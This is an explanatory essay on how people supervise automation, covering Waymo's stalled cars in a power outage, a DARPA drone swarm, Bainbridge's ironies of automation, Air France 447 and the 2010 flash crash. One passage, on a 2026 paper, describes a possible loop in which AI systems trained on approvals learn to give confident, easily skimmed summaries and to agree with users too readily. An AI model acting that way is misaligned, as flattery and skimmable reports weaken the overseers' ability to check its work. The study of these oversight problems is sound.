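On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a junction with an unpowered traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that this is the safest choice.

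Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. The outage also produced "a concentrated spike in these requests" and a backlog, so some responses came late, and the delays added to the existing congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

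Data that Waymo filed with the state regulator showed 1,593 robotaxi stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Together, the stoppages lasted at least 53 hours. Just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 PM, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so some must have stopped more than once. Some reports mistakenly said that 1,500 cars had stalled.

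Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been on duty and free to help San Francisco, each would have been responsible for 11 or 12 cars. If every car had requested help at once and each request had taken a minute, the last car would have waited 11 minutes. The real number of cars per assistant may have been much higher. Waymo declined to disclose it at a city hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

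Some of the waits were dangerous. SFCTA reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", which may be accurate as a count but doesn't convey how serious the consequences were.

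City officials called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times to report the stalled cars, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. So the surge delayed the people who could have told Waymo which cars mattered most.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's account. The power grid failed, but the cars were cautious by design, and one car pausing for a minute to ask for help would not have caused a problem. The cars shared the unlit traffic signals that prompted their requests, the workers who had to answer, and the streets where they stopped. Waymo does not say whether stopped cars led the cars behind them to request help too, so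 nobody outside the company can tell how much of the backlog arose this way.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. This was weak evidence that they would work in a large one, because the work of answering grows in proportion to the number of cars, but the delay stays small until a queue forms and then grows quickly. A company could run such a system for years without learning how many cars it takes for a queue to form.

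Stopping is also a poor default for a car in traffic. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he does not know what Waymo's cars do while they wait for remote help. He distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a safe state by itself, from one that simply pauses. This difference also affects how many cars one person can supervise, because a long queue for help is acceptable if the cars can pull over and wait safely, but even a short one does harm if they wait in the middle of a junction.

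Waymo's remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management there, told the hearing that the company could now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In Sycara and Lewis's terms, the effort becomes constant instead of proportional to the number of cars. This should work much better than hiring hundreds of assistants who would be idle between power cuts. But it also removes a check on individual junctions, and a mistaken message would reach every car at once.

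### One commander and more than 100 robots

The best evidence that one person can supervise a very large number of machines comes from OFFSET, a research programme run by the US military agency DARPA. In November 2021, one of its teams deployed a swarm of small drones and ground robots at an army training site in Kentucky built to look like a small town. A single commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset and out of sight of the vehicles, sent them to search buildings, find simulated enemies and secure a target.

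Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In one two-hour shift, a commander had 81 real vehicles and 125 simulated ones, which looked the same on the display apart from a small marking. The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were above the overload threshold, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. The commanders often crossed the threshold, but "just for a few minutes at a time", Adams told Oregon State University.

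This is far more than any of the studies based on the fan-out formula would suggest, and the exercise used real machines outdoors in cold, windy weather. It deserves more weight than another simulation with four aircraft. The workload figures are less reliable than the exercise itself. They come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had used it for years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of a different task, even though visual work is a large part of supervising a swarm by looking at it. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced most of its readings with random values drawn from the good ones.

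A low workload also does not show that a supervisor has noticed everything. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the longest waits occurred while the supervisor was doing nothing. Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, but did not count the problems the commanders missed.

The commander's work was manageable largely because other people and programs did so much of it.

| Work | Who or what did it |
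|---|---|
| Writing the mission plan | The team, before the shift, with a simulator to test it |
| Choosing which vehicles to send | A dispatcher program, unless the commander named them |
| Finding a path around buildings and other vehicles | Each vehicle |
| Handing over a task when a drone's battery ran low | The drones and the dispatcher program |
| Changing batteries | People in the launch area |
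| Watching for danger to people and equipment | Safety spotters in the field |
| Starting each phase of the plan, sending groups to new targets, helping stuck vehicles | The commander |

The commander usually gave orders to groups. One command could send five drones to inspect a building, four for the walls and one for the roof, and the drones returned on their own when they finished. Commanding a group therefore took about the same effort however many vehicles were in it. A vehicle disabled by a simulated enemy also made its own way to a medic or back to the launch area, so the commander could leave it alone for a long time.

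Another report from the same programme, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes a team that divided the human work differently. It had five roles, including a swarm operator, a "swarm health engineer" and a field operations officer. The commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. Whether one person or several supervised such a swarm depends partly on which team members are counted as supervisors.

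### How the robots blocked one another

The vehicles in the exercise were not independent. They were small and cheap, and their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so they had to keep well apart. Dozens of drones took off from and returned to the same narrow stretch of road. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied how often the drones got in each other's way.

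They analysed the first hour of a shift on 16 November in which the team deliberately tried to launch as many vehicles as possible. The team placed 91 in the launch area, and 74 took part. A drone counted as blocked if it could not find a clear path, and it then hovered and kept trying. Drones were blocked 241 times for a minute or less, about once every 15 seconds, and very rarely for longer. Of the 241 blockages, 195 lasted less than 30 seconds.

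If each of those blockages had needed just 30 seconds of the commander's time, they would have added up to two hours of work in that one hour. The commander helped with some by changing a drone's height slightly or cancelling its task, but most must have cleared by themselves. Brown and Adams ran the same mission plan 20 times in a simulator without the commander's extra orders, and blockages were about as short as in the real shift. The comparison is imperfect because the simulator also had no enemies to send drones home early.

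The commander's orders also caused congestion. In the real shift, minutes with more new orders tended to have more new blockages, with a correlation of 0.45. The simulated vehicles used to increase the vehicle count in other shifts did not add to this congestion, because they could neither block a real drone nor be blocked by one. In the largest single-commander shift for which Adams and colleagues give a breakdown, only 81 of the 206 vehicles were real.

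The designers had dealt with much of this interference before the commander put on the headset. They assigned drones to separate regions and random cruising heights, and tested different spacings and launch schedules in thousands of simulated flights. The results still surprised them. With one set of target buildings, launching the drones in two or three waves caused fewer blockages than launching them all together, but using four or six waves raised the number again. With a similar-looking set in the same town, blockages kept falling as the number of waves increased.

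So the commander supervised the mission, deciding where groups should go next, responding to what they found and rescuing the occasional vehicle that could not recover on its own. The commander did not track how each vehicle affected the others, and could not have done so with 81 real vehicles, which form 3,240 pairs. Congestion was an interaction that the designers already knew about, and each drone could detect and report it, so the exercise did not test whether a commander would notice an interaction that nobody had anticipated.

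Even the known interaction was easy to misread. When Brown and Adams packed the simulated drones most tightly into the Kentucky launch area, the drones had the fewest separate blockages but spent the most time blocked, because drones stuck at the start never reached new obstacles. A commander who judged congestion by the number of separate blockages would have thought the most crowded launch was the least congested.

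## How supervisors lose their understanding of the system and their skill

A supervisor who notices a problem has to work out its cause and correct it. Both tasks take knowledge and skill that people keep up mainly by doing the work, and automation does that work for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, and later researchers have mostly argued about how large the effect is and where it applies.

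### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". They also have to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot cope, which tends to be when the plant is behaving abnormally.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. When the readings swing, the expert cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large.

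Operators also forget what they know about the plant when they don't use it. Operators build this knowledge by acting on the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who has only been watching the automation and has to act within a minute must decide with very little information.

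Greater reliability makes these losses worse because supervisors take manual control less often. Suppose a plant needs manual control once a year and five crews share the shifts, so each crew handles a real case about once every five years. If the automation becomes ten times as reliable, each crew handles one about every 50 years, which is longer than a career.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Imagine a tank with a slowly growing leak and a controller that keeps the level constant by opening an inlet valve. The valve is normally 40% open, and the controller has to open it by another 5 percentage points each hour to make up for the leak. The level stays steady for 12 hours, until the valve is fully open, and then starts to fall. An operator who takes over at that point has to deal with a large leak and can't increase the inflow any further.

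Bainbridge doubted that anyone could check the automation's decisions as it made them, and called doing so "an impossible task". If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, where that was impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training would have to teach general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

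Bainbridge supported some steps of her argument with experiments and others mostly with common sense. She overstated the claim that nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. The rest of the argument does not depend on that claim, because even a perfectly attentive observer gets no practice at the controls.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when automation has taken over so much of a task that they struggle to resume it. One explanation is that they lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

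Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a program that helped people make navigation decisions for a car journey. At the five levels of automation, people decided alone, received advice, approved the program's choice before it took effect, had a chance to veto it, or left everything to the program. The program then failed, and they had to decide for themselves.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had left everything to the program could still report the basic facts, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out a decision to passively receiving one. If they were right, a better display would solve only part of the problem, because these people already had the facts.

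*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes a later experiment with a more dynamic task, which had a similar result. People recovered better from an automation failure if they had still been carrying out part of the task themselves.

### Mode confusion

A supervisor also needs to know what the automation is set to do. Many automatic systems have several modes, and the same command can have different effects in each. Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor believes the system is in one mode but it is in another.

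In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how well airline pilots understood and kept track of their cockpit automation. The pilots managed it well on routine flights, but many did not fully understand how its modes behaved in unusual situations. They also lost track of mode changes, partly because an autopilot can change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. Pilots who haven't changed any settings may reasonably assume that the autopilot is still in the same mode.

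The crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 may have been a case of mode confusion. The crew used the same control to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. According to Endsley, the crew may have entered 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet per minute, so the autopilot, following its instructions exactly, would have made the aircraft descend almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

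*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that researchers should pay more attention to such cases, in which the automation "performs as designed" but its displays leave the crew with an incomplete picture. The crew at Strasbourg needed to connect the number they had entered with the mode that determined its meaning, and looking for a broken part would not have helped them.

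### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, because it had no reliable airspeed. The flight controls also switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

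The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 report. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings were valid again within about a minute of the disconnection, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to work out what was happening from instruments that seemed to make no sense. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

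The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Its designers had programmed it to ignore measurements of the wings' angle to the airflow when the measured speed was below 60 knots, since such readings are normally unreliable. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. It stopped when he pulled the nose up again. A pilot who didn't know how the warning depended on speed could easily conclude that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

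The blocked probes were a component failure, but the crew could have survived it by holding a suitable pitch and engine power. Crews on several earlier flights had recovered after losing their speed readings in cruise. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. This finding closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot had flown nearly all their hours at that height, then disconnected and left them to fly by hand when the aircraft was unusually hard to control.

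The accident shows that trained professionals can fail to regain their understanding of the situation in time, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers need experiments in which many people face the same failure with different amounts of automation.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues say that more automation should improve results and reduce workload while it works, but leave people worse off when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect" because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They had tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

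The meta-analysis measured each relationship with a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better results and −1 if it always goes with worse ones. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after the automation failed, and −0.29 for situation awareness. In experiments that compared automation that analysed information with automation that chose actions, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

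Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief valves with the help of a computerised procedure system that had four degrees of automation. One valve stuck open, and the crews had to isolate it by closing another. Later disturbances exposed the same fault again.

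Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews with more automation had better situation awareness, contrary to the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure.

| | The 2014 meta-analysis | Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly students | Eight licensed crews |
| What failed | The automation itself | A valve in the plant |
| Measure of awareness | Varied, including questions during the task and certain errors | Ratings after each scenario of how important various readings had been |
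| Routine performance | Measured in most experiments | Not measured |

The reply by Wickens and colleagues focused on the second row. The procedure system never stopped working or gave wrong advice, so the crews never had to manage without it. More help from a working system could plausibly make a stuck valve easier to handle. They also objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the ratings may have measured general knowledge of the plant instead of awareness of its current state.

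Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and they still found no effect on response time or task performance. The reanalysis makes a large effect in that simulator unlikely, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the procedure system itself had failed.

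The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, which supported the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these reports too readily. People can misjudge their own performance, but these operators knew the work well and may have noticed a loss of control that would have caused errors in harder scenarios.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already described other studies in realistic settings that did not show the expected losses. In one, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators unfamiliar with it watched. The researchers searched 144 episodes for signs that operators were out of the loop and found 17 possible cases, but closer examination did not show the drop in performance they expected. Jamieson and Skraaning also listed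 five experiments with professionals or realistic simulators that measured situation awareness. Four showed no relationship between awareness and the degree of automation, and one, their own, showed an improvement.

This is weaker support for their position than it first seems. Like the meta-analysis, the list counts any difference that was not statistically significant as zero, and some of the experiments had very few participants. A later study of emergency procedures for nuclear plants (Tao, 2021) found the usual trade-off, in which a high level of automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

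The evidence supports the lumberjack effect fairly well for simple tasks in which the automation stops or makes a mistake. No one has shown that it applies to expert crews who face a fault elsewhere in the plant while their automation keeps working. That situation is closer to an interaction failure, and two of Bainbridge's claims apply to it even if the lumberjack effect does not. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault from an expert, and a crew that rarely handles unusual situations gets little practice at them.

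### Skill loss with AI assistance

The out-of-the-loop experiments lasted hours, long enough for people to lose track of a situation but not to lose a skill. To study skill loss, researchers have to compare how well people work unaided before and after a period of using automation.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues made this comparison for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI program to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. They looked only at examinations done without the program, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

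In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the program was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the program arrived, so the doctors may simply have been more tired. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture.

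Even if the program caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised thousands of times. They may have got used to waiting for the program's marks and searched less actively when it was off, which would be closer to the complacency found in the flight simulator experiments. The effect on patients would be the same, but the remedy would differ, because practice restores a lost skill but may not change a habit of waiting for the machine.

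*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". This position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Some of the reviewed evidence about current supervisors is fairly direct. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some describe feeling distant from the code they have to review. Other evidence is less closely related to supervision. In one study, people who used a language model to write essays had weaker connectivity between brain regions. These people were handing over their own writing, and weaker connectivity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of ability.

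The claim that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them is an inference. A programmer may take shortcuts because they have lost ability or because they face a deadline. A direct test would have to measure the same supervisors' unaided ability over months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues report no such test for AI agents.

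They also describe what they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. A tired supervisor approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would make the next supervisor even less careful. Each step is plausible, and they cite evidence that users prefer AI systems that agree with them too readily. But they do not show the whole loop operating in any deployed system.

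Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect supervisors to adapt to agents as they once adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the person has to keep in mind. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. The first argument is stronger because it identifies a difference in the work itself. Like Bainbridge, they recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without assistance.

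### Knowledge of how the parts affect one another

Unassisted practice works best for skills specific to one task. To handle interaction failures, supervisors also need to know how the parts affect one another, which even an expert in every part may not know.

Suppose an office has a heater that comes on below 22°C and an air conditioner that comes on above 20°C. Between those temperatures both run, and the room may stay at a comfortable 21°C while they work against each other. A supervisor who checks each machine finds the heater correctly warming a room below 22°C and the air conditioner correctly cooling a room above 20°C. The thermometer reading looks normal too. The only sign of trouble is a high electricity bill, which would fall if the air conditioner broke down.

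To explain the bill, the supervisor has to know that both machines respond to the same air. Repairing heaters or approving their settings does not teach this. People replace, adjust and sign off parts one at a time, so routine work mostly exercises their knowledge of single parts. They have to think about the links between parts only when those links cause trouble, which happens less often when automation compensates for small disturbances.

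In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three controlled a simulated remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. When part of a display failed, team members worked around it by telling one another the missing information. In other missions, a researcher played an AI teammate that misunderstood requests. The other two team members mostly repeated the request until the supposed AI complied, or gave up and lost the photograph. Some assumed the mistake was theirs, because they were new to the task and thought the AI should know it better.

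These people could repair the flow of information when they knew what was missing and who had it. But they had no idea what the supposed AI had misunderstood, so they could only ask again. A supervisor of several agents may be in a similar position when one agent's sensible output misleads another.

Researchers have seldom tested how people cope with failures that arise only from the interaction of automated systems. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) proposed a broader definition of automation failure that includes "systemic" failures, such as automation that works correctly but receives bad data from another part of the system. Kanaan and Donmez applied Skraaning and Jamieson's categories to 164 studies of automated driving and found that only two had used a systemic failure.

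Supervisors can be trained for such failures up to a point. An instructor can set up an interaction without telling the trainee what it is, and have the trainee trace it from its effects. Bainbridge recommended this kind of exercise for rare faults, and it would at least give people practice in asking what else a part's output affects. They would also need an accurate account of the current connections. These may stay the same for years in a plant, but a company can change them in an afternoon by adding an agent or giving an existing one access to another database. A supervisor who learned the old connections may not know that they have changed.

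## When the failure develops faster than a person can respond

A supervisor with all the necessary knowledge and skill still needs time to use them. Stepping in can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget,

where the time budget runs from the first detectable sign of a failure to serious harm. Financial markets are a good place to test this condition, because programs do most of the trading and exchanges record it to a fraction of a second. Some market failures were over before anyone could move. Others gave people more than an hour, and they still missed them.

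### How long people take

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which a chess grandmaster took about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king was in checkmate. According to the paper, people in many activities need at least about one second to notice such a cue and physically react.

Someone who has to find the cause of a failure may need 80 to 3,000 times as long as someone who only has to press a button. Supervisors in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation needed 82 seconds on average to solve an aircraft's problem after selecting it. The IChemE Safety Centre allows a plant operator about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process respond. AWS's engineers started at once and still took 50 minutes to trace their outage to DNS.

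An average response time below the budget is not enough, because some responses take much longer than others. If response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5 minutes, about 14% will exceed a budget of 10 minutes.

The time budget itself depends on how quickly the machines act on one another. In a feedback loop with gain *g*, where each trip takes a time τ, a disturbance grows from a detectable size *h* to a harmful size *H* in

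τ × ln(*H*/*h*) / ln(*g*).

The two booksellers' loop multiplied prices by 1.268 each day, so a price took about 29 days to rise from $1,000 to $1 million. If two programs used the same multipliers but completed each round in a millisecond, the same rise would take about 29 milliseconds. Nobody could stop that loop by hand, even though it is no harder to understand.

Supervisors can sometimes save time by stopping the system first and looking for the cause afterwards. This works for a trading program, which can usually stop without danger, but not for an aircraft in flight.

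### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes, with no news that could explain it. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length. The crash started in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares.

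1. At 2:32 PM, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. Other traders bought the contracts at first. They included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought contracts and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.
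3. The high-frequency traders then sold contracts too, in rapid trading that became known as "hot potato" volume. Higher volume allowed the fund's program to sell faster.
4. Buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 PM, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.
5. At that moment an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

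The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

The volume rule in the fund's program created a feedback loop. Suppose other traders resell each contract *k* more times within a minute. Each contract the program sells then adds 1 + *k* contracts to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × (1 + *k*) in the next minute. If *k* is 5, that is 0.54 of a contract, and the program ends up selling about twice as fast as it would if its own sales didn't add to the volume. The loop would grow without limit only if *k* exceeded 10. On these assumptions, the rule could have made the selling much worse, but it probably would not have caused a crash without the withdrawal of buyers.

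On this account, the flash crash was almost purely an interaction failure. The program sold its set share of the volume, the fast traders limited their holdings, and the buyers protected themselves from a falling market. Some individual shares fared much worse than the index. Between 2:40 and 3:00 PM, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many began as ordinary customer orders, including stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level. The brokers' systems carried out those instructions correctly when hardly anyone was buying.

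The fund's staff had 13 minutes to stop the program, but the last part of the fall was much faster. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the CME, described a drop of 12.75 index points, a little over 1%, in about 500 milliseconds. Several traders had sold a total of just 1,100 contracts. Nobody could have noticed that drop and responded before it was over, but the exchange's rule took effect in time, without anyone having to know the cause.

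CME Group pointed out in testimony that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while shares, which had no such rule, continued to fall steeply. The exchange had an interest in crediting its rule, and prices might have been about to turn anyway. But the two markets had moved almost together until then, so the difference is still fairly good evidence that the pause helped.

### The dispute over what caused it

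The official report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. It does not name the fund, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed (CNNMoney, 2010). The company said that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded from account-level records of E-mini trades that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse. These traders were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved. On a calm day this makes prices change a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buy orders faster, which increases volatility and makes the high-frequency traders act faster still.

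Other researchers doubt that the fund's sale mattered so much. Nanex, a company that analyses market data, blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's data feed. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports Nanex's finding that the fund's program had waited for buyers instead of chasing them. Nanex also found that most of the program's sales came after prices had reached their lowest point. The official figures fit this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the pause. But those sales could still have started the fall. If Nanex is right about the delayed data, the crash was also partly a component failure.

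Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, offer a further explanation. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in different markets aligned, so a large seller in one market can draw on buyers in all of them. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers. In the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers report that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first shares to show the mismatch were the first to crash. They call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because arbitrageurs may instead have stopped trading in response to the early stages of the crash.

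In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”* (Peterson, 2015) reports the allegation that he made $40 million in profit. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, studied the trading in milliseconds and thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, as Fortune (2016) reported. Like the regulators, they blamed market conditions together with a large and badly executed sale.

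Several of these explanations can be true together, since a large sale would do more damage in a market that arbitrageurs had already left. But specialists with complete trading records still disagreed years later, so a supervisor could hardly have identified the cause in 13 minutes. A rule that required a diagnosis before anyone stopped trading would therefore not have helped that afternoon.

### Knight Capital

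Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

The program took each customer's order and sent out smaller orders until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. From 27 July, Knight's staff installed new code for it on seven of eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the part that checked whether an order was complete, and they never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

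When the market opened at 9:30 AM, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to fill customer orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

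Knight's staff had a warning well before this. From about 8:01 AM, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them as they arrived. The first came 89 minutes before the market opened, which would have been plenty of time to keep one program from trading.

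When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large volume of shares building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing volume had come from.

The engineers then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so they started making the same mistake as the eighth. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable because the fault appeared on its first day, but a wrong guess was very expensive while the program was connected to the market. If losses grew at a steady rate, Knight would have lost about $50 million had it disconnected the program after five minutes.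 The SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight's loss came mainly from a component failure, because one server had the wrong code and an old function no longer stopped when it should. Interaction made the loss worse, since one part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the program placing new orders. The case is better evidence of how slowly people respond than of how interaction failures arise.

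An earlier mistake had given Knight a chance to review its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop a faulty system from sending orders.

### Price moves too brief for a person to act on

Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves that no person could have interrupted. They counted a move if the price changed in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or more than a dozen per trading day, and some lasted only 25 milliseconds. The final version of the study appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

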